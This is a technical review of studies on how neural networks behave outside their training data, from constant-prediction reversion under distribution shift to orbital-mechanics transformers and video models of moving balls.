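For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a fraction q_k of the training labels belongs to class k and the model gives that class probability p_k for every input, the average loss is −Σ q_k log p_k. This equals the entropy of q, which is fixed, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖p), which is zero only when p = q. The best constant prediction therefore matches the label frequencies. If the training set is 70% cats and 30% dogs, the model should always predict 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

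They trained convolutional networks and a text transformer on eight datasets. The artificial shifts included corrupting CIFAR10's small photographs and blurring faces whose age the model had to predict. The natural shifts included going from photographs to sketches and paintings, from product pictures to clip art, from skin images taken in some countries to those from others, and from one group of Amazon reviewers to another.

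To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart, and 1 means it always can. They measured how far the model's predictions were from the optimal constant using KL divergence, or squared distance for models trained on squared error. With ten equally common classes, a fully confident prediction has a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 from the constant, and a prediction that has fully reverted to the constant has a divergence of zero. The distance tended to fall as the shift score rose, under all three loss functions they tried.

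The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the rest. To amplify the shift, Kang, Setlur and colleagues kept only the reviews that the model misclassified, and models tend to be less confident about those anyway. Models that predict a mean and a standard deviation provide more convincing evidence. A general shrinking of outputs could explain why classifiers become less certain, but it would also shrink the predicted standard deviation. Instead, the predicted standard deviation grew as the shift increased, which is consistent with the large standard deviation of the optimal constant for these models.

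Since the default answer depends on the loss, a designer can choose it. In one test, models predicted the reward for each action on CIFAR10, which was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any fixed class earns 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average, so a model that has reverted to predicting these average rewards will abstain. The models did abstain more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label.

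### How the biases take over

Each layer of a network multiplies its input features by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies the activation function. Kang, Setlur and colleagues observe that a trained weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, roughly those that the training features occupy. In their explanation, features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the multiplication yields smaller values. The next layer weakens the signal further, and near the output the values come mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input.

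Suppose the last layer computes a ball's speed from two features as 3.25 + 0.75a + 0·b. On the training videos, a runs from −1 to 1 and b stays near zero, so the predicted speeds run from 2.5 to 4.0. An unfamiliar video might give a = 0.1 and b = 0.99. Its feature vector is about as long as that of a training video at the edge of the range, but the layer predicts 3.33, close to the mean.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues checked these steps on rotated handwritten digits and noisy CIFAR10 images. In the later layers, the product of weights and features shrank as the shift grew, and a smaller share of the features lay along the strongest directions of the weights. When they set a late layer's features to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the output closely matched the optimal constant. A larger network trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same trends.

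Their theory explains the shrinking better than it explains the match with the constant. For a simplified ReLU network with one final bias and two classes labelled −1 and +1, they prove that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This gives the optimal constant only if those examples contain the two classes in the same proportions as the whole training set.

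They also found two exceptions. The first involved adversarial digits, which are images altered to make a classifier fail. These were easier to distinguish from the training data than ordinary test digits were, but the classifier's predictions for them were further from the constant. The second involved the model that predicts age from a face. Blur moved its predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away and made the predicted ages higher. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In both cases, the internal features became larger instead of smaller.

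### Large inputs and strange inputs

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every internal feature and the output. Scaling up an input therefore enlarges the features, however unfamiliar the input becomes. Corrupting an image generally does not enlarge them, because pixel values have fixed limits. A noisy photograph differs from a clean one mainly in direction. The theory of Kang, Setlur and colleagues also limits inputs to a length of at most 1.

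Suppose an unfamiliar direction shrinks the features to a tenth of their usual size. If the input is also a hundred times longer than a training input, the features are ten times larger than usual and the output follows Xu's straight line. If the input is the same length as a training input, the features stay at a tenth of their usual size and the biases dominate. This is consistent with the two exceptions, where the features grew without any large increase in the input.

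Activation functions that level off behave differently, because their outputs cannot keep growing. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input goes to infinity, and another constant as it goes to minus infinity. The sine network of Aguilar and colleagues levelled off because it had tanh units. The constants depend on the trained weights and need not equal the training mean or the network's value at the edge of the training data. The proof also does not set a fixed distance at which the curve must be nearly flat.

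Transformers for tables can also give constant answers far from their data, but for a different reason. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses models in the same family as TabPFN, which nearly clamped its answers on the power law. These models weight the training rows by attention, much as the copying machine weights its stored balls. The paper assumes that the weights become practically equal for far-off queries, so every such query gets the same prediction. If attention instead concentrated on a single row as the query moved away, the model would come closer to copying that row.

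### Telling the mean from the nearest case

Kang, Setlur and colleagues computed the distance between the network's prediction and the constant answer for each image, then averaged the distances. The average fell, which points to constant reversion, because confident copies of training labels would have kept it large. Averaging the predictions first could not have separated the two explanations. A prediction of "70% cat, 30% dog" for one corrupted cat image suggests reversion to label frequencies, but confident copies of different labels could average to the same figures over many images. A video generator's seed-specific defaults can likewise average to the training mean.

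For a predictor that outputs a number, changing the training set gives a cleaner test. Suppose the training set has 1,000 balls spread evenly from 2.5 to 4.0, and after each change to the set we retrain the model and test it on a ball at 1.0.

| Training set | Mean speed | Nearest speed to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 balls | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| With 1,000 more balls at 4.0 | 3.63 | 2.5 |
| With one more ball at 2.0 | 3.25 | 2.0 |

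Adding more balls at 4.0 should raise the answer of a model that reverts to the mean, but not that of a model that copies the nearest training case. Adding one ball at 2.0 should mainly affect the model that copies, if it fits single examples closely. Each retraining starts from new random weights, so the comparison needs several runs per row.

### Structural variability

Dakhmouche and Gorji also propose a property, structural variability, that they think separates physical laws from networks. A model has it if its building blocks satisfy sufficiently different differential equations, judged by their order and algebraic type. Sine and cosine both satisfy y″ + y = 0, so they have the same structure, even though they are orthogonal over a full period. The exponential satisfies y′ = y and so has a different structure.

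More precisely, a model that adds up building blocks lacks this property if all the blocks satisfy the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients, whatever the weights. The blocks 1 and x, for instance, always satisfy y″ = 0. Their Proposition 1 then states that for any margin M, some smooth function fits the training data as closely as one likes, yet every version of the model differs from it by more than M somewhere. As with the many continuations of the sine, one constructs it by adding a function that is zero at every training input. Here the added function is large and does not satisfy the equation.

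This is true, but the gap can appear between two training points as easily as beyond the last one, so the proposition is more about what a model can represent than about extrapolation. It also does not apply to tanh networks, because tanh satisfies no linear equation of this kind. The argument against those networks therefore depends on the separate proof that they level off.

As a first remedy, Dakhmouche and Gorji added together sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. On the sine function, this reduced the mean squared error beyond the training range from 1.172 to 0.082. Always answering zero would have done better than 1.172, since its error can never exceed 1. On the tanh function, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, it fell by 23% for the shortest forecast window but only 1% for the longest. A sum of functions that level off also levels off, so this design can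 delay the failure but not prevent it.

### Inferring the links between magnets

Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026), in *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, compared architectures on a problem where the answer is a graph. Their system has 12 spins, which are tiny magnets, and the average magnetisation m_i of each one follows

dm_i/dt = −m_i + tanh(βJ Σ_j A_ij m_j),

where β is one over the temperature, J is the strength of the interaction, and A_ij is 1 if spins i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. A network receives the trajectories of all the spins and must decide which of the 66 possible pairs are linked. In principle, someone who knew the equation could apply the inverse of tanh to dm_i/dt + m_i and solve a linear system for the links, given sufficiently varied and precise trajectories. That method would work on any lattice.

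Each lattice had links between 25 of its 66 pairs, so always answering "no link" is right for the other 41, or 62.1%. Zhu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, a graph network, a Transformer and a convolution–Transformer hybrid on 35,000 trajectories at temperature 1. On familiar lattices the Transformer did best, with about 90% accuracy when training covered 50 lattices. On new lattices, the convolutional networks did better than the Transformer. The deeper convolutional network's accuracy rose from about 56% after training on 10 lattices to about 61% after training on 50. That is still below the 62.1% from always answering "no link", so the rise need not mean that the network was learning a rule.

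The deeper convolutional network may have improved on new lattices by predicting fewer links, without learning any physics. On familiar lattices, it predicted about 18 links after training on 10 lattices and only about 3 after training on 50. Placing 18 links at random would score 55.5% on average, and placing 3 at random would score 61.0%. This explanation assumes that the network predicted similar numbers of links on new lattices.

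The optimal constant would produce these nearly empty graphs. With 25 links among 66 pairs, the best constant probability for a link is about 0.38, which always rounds to "no link". But the network also gave such graphs on familiar lattices, so it had learned this default in training rather than adopting it only far from the training data. In a control with 33 links, where the best constant is 0.5 and rounding favours neither answer, several models predicted close to the right number of links over a wide range of temperatures.

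Temperature changes are harder to interpret. At temperature 0.05 the Transformer still had an accuracy of about 75%. At high temperatures all five models fell below 62.1%, but the tanh term nearly vanishes there, and each spin decays in much the same way regardless of its links. The trajectories contain little usable information about the graph, so failure at high temperatures is weaker evidence about what a network learned than failure on new lattices at temperature 1.

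The Transformer kept predicting many links, about 21 at temperature 0.05 and 18 at temperatures above 10, but put many of them in the wrong places. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it preserves the link density of its training graphs. Link counts cannot show whether it also reproduces particular training lattices, which would be reversion to the nearest training case, but this could be tested by comparing each predicted graph with all 50 training lattices.

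## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction with and without Kepler's law

Planetary orbits allow a cleaner comparison than the magnets, because physicists know the law and several groups have applied very different models to it. Kepler's third law connects the time T that a planet takes to circle its star with its average distance a from the star and the star's mass M. With T in years, a in astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and M in multiples of the Sun's mass, the law is

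T² = a³/M.

Taking logarithms gives

log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M.

For stars of equal mass, a plot of log T against log a is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1.5. At a fixed distance, a plot of log T against log M has a slope of −0.5. A planet 0.5 AU from a star like the Sun has a period of 129 days, and one at 5 AU has a period of 11.2 years.

### Exoplanets beyond half an astronomical unit

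Aguilar and colleagues used data from NASA's Exoplanet Archive on planets that orbit other stars. They trained models on the 1,881 planets closer to their star than 0.5 AU and tested them on 481 planets farther out. Each model predicted a planet's orbital period from its distance to the star and the star's mass. The error is again the average absolute error divided by the average true value, so planets with long periods count the most.

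| Inputs | Model | Error within 0.5 AU | Error beyond 0.5 AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, M | Network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| log a, log M | Network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| log a, log M | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| log a, log M | SINDy | 3.9% | 2.1% |

Linear regression on the logarithms was as accurate for the outer planets as for the inner ones. Its slopes were 1.493 and −0.493. The first is slightly below the 1.5 of Kepler's law, but the difference has little effect. From 0.5 to 5 AU, the predicted period grows by a factor of 31.1 instead of 31.6.

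Some of the remaining error probably comes from the data, since an 8% error in a star's recorded mass shifts the predicted period by about 4%. The archive may also make the law look somewhat more accurate than it is, because astronomers often use Kepler's law to calculate a planet's distance from its period and its star's mass. Some entries therefore fit the law by construction, although the networks had the same data.

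The network with logarithmic inputs had the same information as the regression and almost the same error on the inner planets. But on the outer planets, its error was less than a quarter lower than that of the network with raw inputs. As with the power law, the test cases are still outside the training range after taking logarithms, and only the regression has to follow a straight line there.

Even a network that continued in a straight line beyond its training data, as the ReLU networks of Xu and colleagues did, would need the right slope at the edge of that data. If its slope were 1.1 instead of 1.5 from 0.5 AU outwards, it would predict a period 60% too short at 5 AU. A network that levelled off at the edge, as tanh networks eventually do, would predict about 129 days there, 3% of the true period. The error of 60.9% therefore shows that the right coordinates are not enough when the function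 class does not continue the line.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Kepler's law describes orbits, and Newton's law of gravitation explains them. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. For a planet of mass m on a circular orbit, this pull, GMm/a², has to equal the force that keeps the planet on the circle, 4π²ma/T². Solving for the period gives T² = 4π²a³/(GM), which is Kepler's law in other units. A model that had learned Newton's law could also answer questions about forces, which the shape of an orbit alone does not settle.

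In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network makes this step. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets orbiting a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses at average distances of 0.3 to 42 AU. The transformer learned to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones, recorded at intervals of a week or six months. On new solar systems from the same distribution, its R² was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from repeating the last position.

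They then fine-tuned the transformer, training it further on the new task of predicting the gravitational force on each planet. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the true forces at 1% of the time steps, and it predicted the rest poorly.

A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 9,000 of them, plus two time steps from each of the other 1,000. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The search could use the two masses and the distance. On five samples of 1,000 predictions, it returned five different formulas, among them

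F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The search may account for some of the variety. In the simulations, a planet has at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, the formula with the two cosines always gives 0.540, which amounts to a constant force. The search may have found no clear pattern in that sample. It did not recover Newton's law from any of the five samples.

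Vafa and colleagues chose test cases whose states were close to those in the fine-tuning data, so this was not a test outside the training range. As a control, they gave the true state, including the masses, to a nearest-neighbour rule that used the two closest stored cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that rule's predictions in all five samples. Copying nearby cases was therefore enough to recover the law here, provided that the rule compared cases by the right quantities.

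However, the nearest-neighbour control had one advantage, which was that it received each planet's mass directly. The transformer could barely infer the mass from the positions, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. The two labelled time steps per test system were meant to make up for this, but the transformer would have had to connect them with the right system. This difference explains two other results less easily. In the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues had rescaled the forces for each planet so that they no longer depended on its mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, where both bodies move noticeably. The recovered formula was then m₁/eʳ, which does fall with distance, but falls too fast at long range and omits the second mass.

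### Positions on a line

Vafa and colleagues also tried a much simpler world, in which an agent moves along a row of two to five positions. They trained the models to predict the next move (left, right or stay) from the earlier moves alone. With five positions, the top prediction was a legal move every time.

To test whether the models kept track of the agent's position, the researchers fine-tuned them on 100 sequences randomly labeled 0 or 1, with the same label for all sequences that ended at the same position. A model that represents the position should treat those sequences alike. On a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1, the transformer scored 0.48 with five positions, and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78. Scores were higher for shorter rows. The models had learned only part of the state, a milder failure than the one with orbits.

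The models confused two positions more often when the same moves were legal at both. In a row of five, for example, the three inner positions allow the same moves, while each end rules one out. Similarly, when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct an Othello board from the list of moves, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. Training to predict the next move had preserved the distinctions needed for that prediction and blurred some of the others. An orbit predictor could also fail to represent force, since it can continue an ellipse without calculating one.

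### A graph network with Newtonian structure

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's formula from real data. They used 30 years of positions and velocities for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in total. Their model was a graph network with a node for every body and a link between every pair. A small network computed the force along each link, and the model predicted each body's acceleration from these forces.

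Much of Newtonian mechanics was in the model before training began:

- Bodies act on each other in pairs, and the forces on a body add up.
- The force depends on the displacement between the two bodies and on one adjustable number per body, but not on where the pair is in space.
- The two forces within a pair are equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law.
- A body's acceleration is the total force divided by its adjustable number. This is Newton's second law, and it gives the number the role of a mass.

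Lemos and colleagues also rotated the training data at random, so that no direction would be special, and used the logarithm of the distance. In the symbolic regression, they allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, supplied the distance as an input and favoured short formulas. The method still had to infer from the data the value of G, the masses of all bodies except the Sun, and how the force depends on distance and mass.

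The formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's. The masses from the network were off by 9.1% on average. After Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that have little gravitational effect on others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's effect on others.

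The formula also predicted the following three years better than the network it came from, whose orbits began to drift from the true ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to hold at any scale, even for galaxies, but the network to hold only for inputs that resemble its training data. The three-year test used the same 31 bodies at similar distances, so it did not test the claim about galaxies, which rests on the formula being Newton's. Aguilar and colleagues, by contrast, did test the exoplanet regression on wider orbits.

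### Does fine-tuning disturb what it measures?

Vafa and colleagues judged their transformer after changing its weights, and the change may have damaged what they were looking for. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbital experiment but froze the trained transformer and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of its internal activations, to predict the force. They tested on 50 sets of simulations with parameters outside the original training distribution.

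| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen transformer | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small network on the frozen transformer | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The gap between the first two rows shows that the transformer had already done part of the computation that turns positions into forces. Fine-tuning the whole model then undid much of it. Distance and speed became harder to decode from the later layers, but the star's mass did not.

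Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of exactly 1. That objection applies to the test on our own solar system but not to the larger test of Vafa and colleagues, where the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses and the formulas were still wrong. Fine-tuning could still have done damage there for other reasons. The comparison between the probe and the fine-tuned model may also be uneven. In their fluid experiments, Internò and colleagues fitted the probes to data from the original training distribution. If they did the same for orbits, the probe was fitted to examples with many star masses, while the fine-tuning data had only one.

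Symbolic regression on the frozen transformer's probe output also failed to recover Newton's full law. It gave 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. In the true law, the star's mass multiplies 1/r², so doubling the mass doubles the whole force. A correlation of 0.91 with an average error of about a quarter is good evidence that the activations carry information about the force, but it falls well short of an exact law.

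Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had already learned. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original model predicted poorly, and a probe of the frozen model reached a correlation of only 0.21 with the gas's internal energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, so the model had evidently learned the relation during the test.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original transformer failed to learn forces and look for the cause in how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token with random starting values, so the tokens did not initially encode which bins were close together in space. In the released model, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an R² of about 0.86. That is too rough for reliable distances,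 let alone forces, though the probe results of Internò and colleagues suggest that later layers may improve on it.

The bins also hide the effect of gravity between one observation and the next. For short time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + Δt²·A(t),

where A is the acceleration. For the Earth and a time step of one week, the last term is about 0.0145 AU, almost exactly the width of one bin. At 10 AU it is a hundred times smaller. A network with weekly positions of an outer planet therefore cannot work out the pull from a few consecutive tokens. It has to use a long stretch of the orbit, which favours fitting a curve.

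Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the input positions during training, so that small errors would not build up as the model continued an orbit. When their transformer had a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and extended it. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the force. All their simulated planets circled a star of the same mass, so two positions are in principle enough to continue the orbit. If the stars vary in mass, as in the data of Vafa and colleagues, a model needs at least three positions to determine the strength of the star's pull.

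### Decodable, used and extended

These studies can seem to contradict each other because "the model has learned the law" can mean three things. The law may be decodable, meaning that a simple readout of the model's activations gives the force. The model may use the law, meaning that its predictions depend on the force it has computed. Or the model may extend the law, meaning that its predictions stay correct outside the range of its training data.

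A probe could decode a force from a model's activations even if the model never used that force to predict the planet's next position. A model that fits ellipses has to track the planet's distance from the star, and for a given star, that distance determines the acceleration. Testing whether the model uses the force requires an intervention, such as changing the activations so that the probe decodes a stronger force and checking whether the predicted orbit bends more sharply. This test is unnecessary for the graph network of Lemos and colleagues, because its architecture lets positions affect accelerations only through the forces between pairs of bodies.

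Fine-tuning tests whether a model uses the law when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of this test, without changing any weights, on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's whole trajectory and ten of its 450 force values, and asked it to fill in the rest. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training text.

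The graph network computes forces at every step, but according to Lemos and colleagues it is accurate only near its training data, so computing forces does not guarantee that a model will extend the law. It isn't necessary either, since the exoplanet regression extends Kepler's law to wide orbits with two slopes and an intercept.

The orbital transformer's R² of 0.9999 comes from new solar systems within the training distribution, and the correlation of 0.91 is for its force readout, not its predicted positions. The transformer has no tokens for coordinates beyond 50 AU, so it could not place a planet at 60 AU on the star's horizontal axis, whatever law it had learned. A heavier star would make a better test. Around a star of 10 solar masses, a planet on a circular orbit at 1 AU moves at exactly the escape speed for a star of 5 solar masses. A transformer that extended the law would predict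 a circular orbit with a period of about 115 days. One that treated the star as having only 5 solar masses, the training limit, would predict that the planet escapes along an open curve.

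## Moving balls outside the trained range of speeds and sizes

Kang and colleagues tested video models on balls that were slower, faster, smaller or larger than any in the training videos, much as the orbital transformer could be tested with a heavier star. They presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Later papers call their simulator PhyWorld, after the project's name.

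### The simulator and the models

An object's exact position and speed are often hard to determine in real footage, so Kang and colleagues generated videos of plain coloured shapes in a flat world ten units by ten. The videos show three processes. In uniform motion, a ball moves horizontally at a constant speed. In an elastic collision, two balls move towards each other and bounce apart without losing energy. In parabolic motion, a ball sets off horizontally and falls under gravity.

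All balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass. Apart from the starting position, a video of uniform or parabolic motion depends only on the ball's radius and initial speed. A collision depends on the radii and initial speeds of both balls. In the training videos, radii ran from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1.0 to 4.0. The out-of-range radii were 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, and the out-of-range speeds were 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.0. Some tests used out-of-range values only for size, some only for speed and some for both.

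The falling ball adds relatively little to these tests because gravity has the same strength in every video and accelerates large and small balls equally. A ball with an unfamiliar speed therefore falls the same way as the training balls. Only its horizontal motion is new, and that is uniform motion again.

The models are diffusion transformers (DiTs), which divide a compressed video into small blocks of space and time and use attention to relate every block to every other. The four sizes, from DiT-S to DiT-XL, have 22.5, 89.5, 310 and 456 million weights. Kang and colleagues trained them separately for each process, from random weights, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Only the network that compresses the videos was already trained on ordinary images and videos.

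Each video has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. A model receives the first three, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the other 29. Tripling the training time gave similar results, as did doubling the resolution from 128 to 256 pixels per side.

### Measuring the speed of a generated ball

To score a video, a program finds the centre of each ball by averaging the positions of the pixels of its colour. It then calculates the ball's velocity from the change in position between frames. The error for one video is

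e = (1 / (N·|T|)) · Σ_i Σ_{t∈T} |v_i(t) − v̂_i(t)|,

where N is the number of balls, T is the set of frames that count, |T| is the number of those frames, v_i(t) is the measured velocity of ball i and v̂_i(t) is its true velocity in the simulator. Frames in which part of a ball is off the screen do not count. For collisions, only the frames after the impact do.

Even a perfect video would have a small measured error, because locating a ball from its pixels is slightly inexact. On the simulator's own videos, the error is 0.010 for uniform motion, 0.012 for collisions and 0.021 for falling balls. Compressing and decompressing these videos gives errors of 0.011, 0.013 and 0.021. The compressed videos therefore keep nearly all the information about speed, so much larger errors must come from the diffusion model.

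If the frame shows the whole simulated world, one unit of length is 12.8 pixels. A speed error of 0.012 throughout the 29 generated frames puts the ball less than half a pixel out of place by the end. DiT-L's error outside the training range, 0.427, puts it 16 pixels out of place, an eighth of the frame's width.

### More videos and larger models

| Source of the uniform-motion videos | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
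|---|---|---|
| Simulator (measuring error only) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| DiT-B, 3 million training videos | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| DiT-L, 3 million training videos | 0.012 | 0.427 |

Kang and colleagues found that larger models and more data both reduced the error inside the training range. DiT-S trained on 30,000 videos had an error of 0.022, while DiT-L trained on 3 million came within 0.002 of the measuring error. Outside the range, errors were at least about ten times larger for all three processes, and neither larger models nor more data reliably reduced them. On uniform motion, DiT-B had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. DiT-XL did no better outside the range on uniform motion, so Kang and colleagues did not train it on the other two processes.

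Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found this kind of gap in *Learning How the World Evolves*. They trained DiT-S on their own videos from this simulator and measured errors in position instead of velocity. For uniform motion, the error was 0.081 inside the training range and 0.705 outside it.

If size-only, speed-only and combined tests were equally common, as were slow and fast test speeds, edge clamping would give an average error of about 0.62. Always producing the middle speed of 2.5 would give about 1.87. The average errors of DiT-B and DiT-L are below both figures, which suggests that their generated speeds still partly followed the true ones outside the training range. The comparison is loose, because a larger share of size-only tests would lower the figure for clamping.

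Unsurprisingly, more data did not help, since all of it came from the same range. Kang and colleagues took the training speeds and sizes from a regular grid. If the grid had as many speeds as sizes, neighbouring speeds were about 0.017 apart in the smallest training set for uniform motion and 0.0017 apart in the largest. But for a test ball at 0.5, the nearest training speed was 1.0 in both sets. The extra videos added speeds and sizes within a range that the models already predicted well, much as extra points on x² between fixed limits mostly improved the fit between those limits.

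These results are good evidence that scaling does not help at the scales tested if the range of the training data stays the same. They do not show what would happen if the range grew along with the number of videos. Kang and colleagues conclude more broadly on their project page that video generation fails to learn physical laws from video data even with scaling. A model pretrained on a huge, varied collection of videos is a different case, because its training data may contain most of the speeds and sizes in the test. Kang and colleagues mostly avoided such models because nobody could have known which tests were outside the training data.

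They did fine-tune one pretrained model, Stable Video Diffusion, on uniform motion. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside, both worse than for DiT-B. They attribute this to the difference between internet videos and plain moving shapes. The result shows that pretraining does not always prevent failure outside the training range, but it is weak evidence about pretrained models in general. This model's predictions were inaccurate even at familiar speeds, and fine-tuning on a narrow range may have damaged what it learned in pretraining, as seems to have happened with the orbital transformer.

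### A gap between slow and fast balls

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues kept the number of training videos at 200,000 and changed which speeds they covered. In one training set, every ball moved at a speed of either 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0, so the middle five sixths of the range was missing. They gave the model opening frames of balls moving at the missing speeds. In the videos the model generated, the balls tended to speed up or slow down after those frames until they moved like the fast or slow balls in the training videos.

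With a narrower gap, the model correctly continued the motion at most of the missing speeds. Putting some of the missing speeds back into the training set also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed the same, so the improvement came from covering more speeds rather than from more data.

The wide gap is a clear case of nearest-case reversion, but the average error alone could not have shown this. The training speeds have a mean of 2.5, the exact middle of the gap. For test speeds spread evenly across the gap, jumping to the nearest edge gives an average error of 0.625, and so does always producing 2.5. The difference is visible only in the individual videos, because a model that reverted to the mean would generate balls of medium speed, whereas this one tended to generate fast and slow balls. Kang and colleagues found more signs of copying when they added mirrored videos and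 when they tested colour, shape, size and speed against one another.

A predictor can succeed in a narrow gap without using the law of inertia. The copying machine described earlier makes the same transition if it stores one ball at each edge of the gap and has a bandwidth of 0.5.

| Stored speeds | True speed of the test ball | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 and 3.75 | 2.0 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
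| 2.25 and 2.75 | 2.4 | 2.48 | 0.08 |

Both test balls are 30% of the way across their gap. In the wide gap, the nearer stored ball gets almost all the weight and the machine copies it. In the narrow gap, the two stored balls get similar weights, and their average happens to be close to the correct answer. A video model could interpolate across a small gap in a similar way and still fail across a large one, without any change in what it has learned about motion.

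### Holes in the collision data

For collisions, Kang and colleagues removed square regions from the set of initial velocities. Each point in this set is a pair of velocities, one for each ball, so each square excludes a range of combinations. At each test point, they averaged the error over a grid of ball sizes.

When training data surrounded the hole, the error inside it was small and comparable to the error on the training region. According to the project page, this was true even of a very large hole. Errors were large at velocities outside the convex hull of the training data.

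The physics of a collision is more complicated than that of a single ball. If v₁ and v₂ are the velocities before the impact and m₁ and m₂ the masses, the first ball leaves with velocity

u₁ = [(m₁ − m₂)·v₁ + 2m₂·v₂] / (m₁ + m₂).

Swapping the indices gives the velocity of the second ball. For example, a ball of radius 1 moving right at speed 3 might hit a ball of radius 1.5 moving left at speed 2. In two dimensions, mass grows with the square of the radius, so the masses are in the ratio 1 to 2.25. After the impact, the small ball moves left at about 3.9 and the large one moves right at about 1.1.

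Kang and colleagues call this a nonlinear function, which is true when the sizes vary. For any fixed pair of sizes, though, u₁ is a weighted sum of v₁ and v₂, so linear interpolation across the hole would be exact. The holes tested whether the models could fill in a linear relation between the velocities, although the models had to do this from pixels and for many pairs of sizes.

Copying the nearest training collision would not have been accurate enough. Two balls of equal mass exchange velocities when they collide. If the hole is one unit wide in each direction, the nearest training collision differs from the test case in one of the two velocities, by one sixth of a unit on average. Copying its outcome gives one ball the right velocity and the other a velocity that is off by that amount, so the average error is about 0.08. This error would grow in proportion to the hole's width, and it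 is already well above the measuring error for collisions, which is 0.012. An error close to that of the training region therefore suggests interpolation rather than copying.

### Why the hull is not enough

The project page concludes from both experiments that the model interpolates well even when the data are extremely sparse. That fits the collision holes but not the wide speed gap. A ball at 2.5 is inside the convex hull of the training speeds, with data on both sides, but the model still failed there when the nearest training speeds were 1.25 and 3.75. The gap experiment shows that the distance to those data also matters.

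Distance from the training data may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments. The centre of a square hole 2.5 units wide would be 1.25 from the nearest training data, as far as the centre of the speed gap. But the hole has data all around it and leaves out only combinations of speeds. If a hole covers all collisions in which both balls move at between 2 and 3, the training set still contains collisions in which the first ball moves at 2.5 and the second at 1.5, and others in which the speeds are swapped. Each ball therefore still appears in training at every speed in the hole. With the speed gap, no training video shows a ball moving at 2.5.

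Collisions can also make balls move faster than they did before impact. With the sizes and speeds used in the scaling experiment, a ball of radius 0.7 that meets one of radius 1.5 head-on, both moving at 4, rebounds at about 9.1. The collision videos therefore contained balls much faster than 4, but only after an impact. This was evidently not enough, because the models still made large errors on incoming balls at 4.5 to 6.0. A model may have to be trained on a speed as an incoming speed before it can combine it with others.

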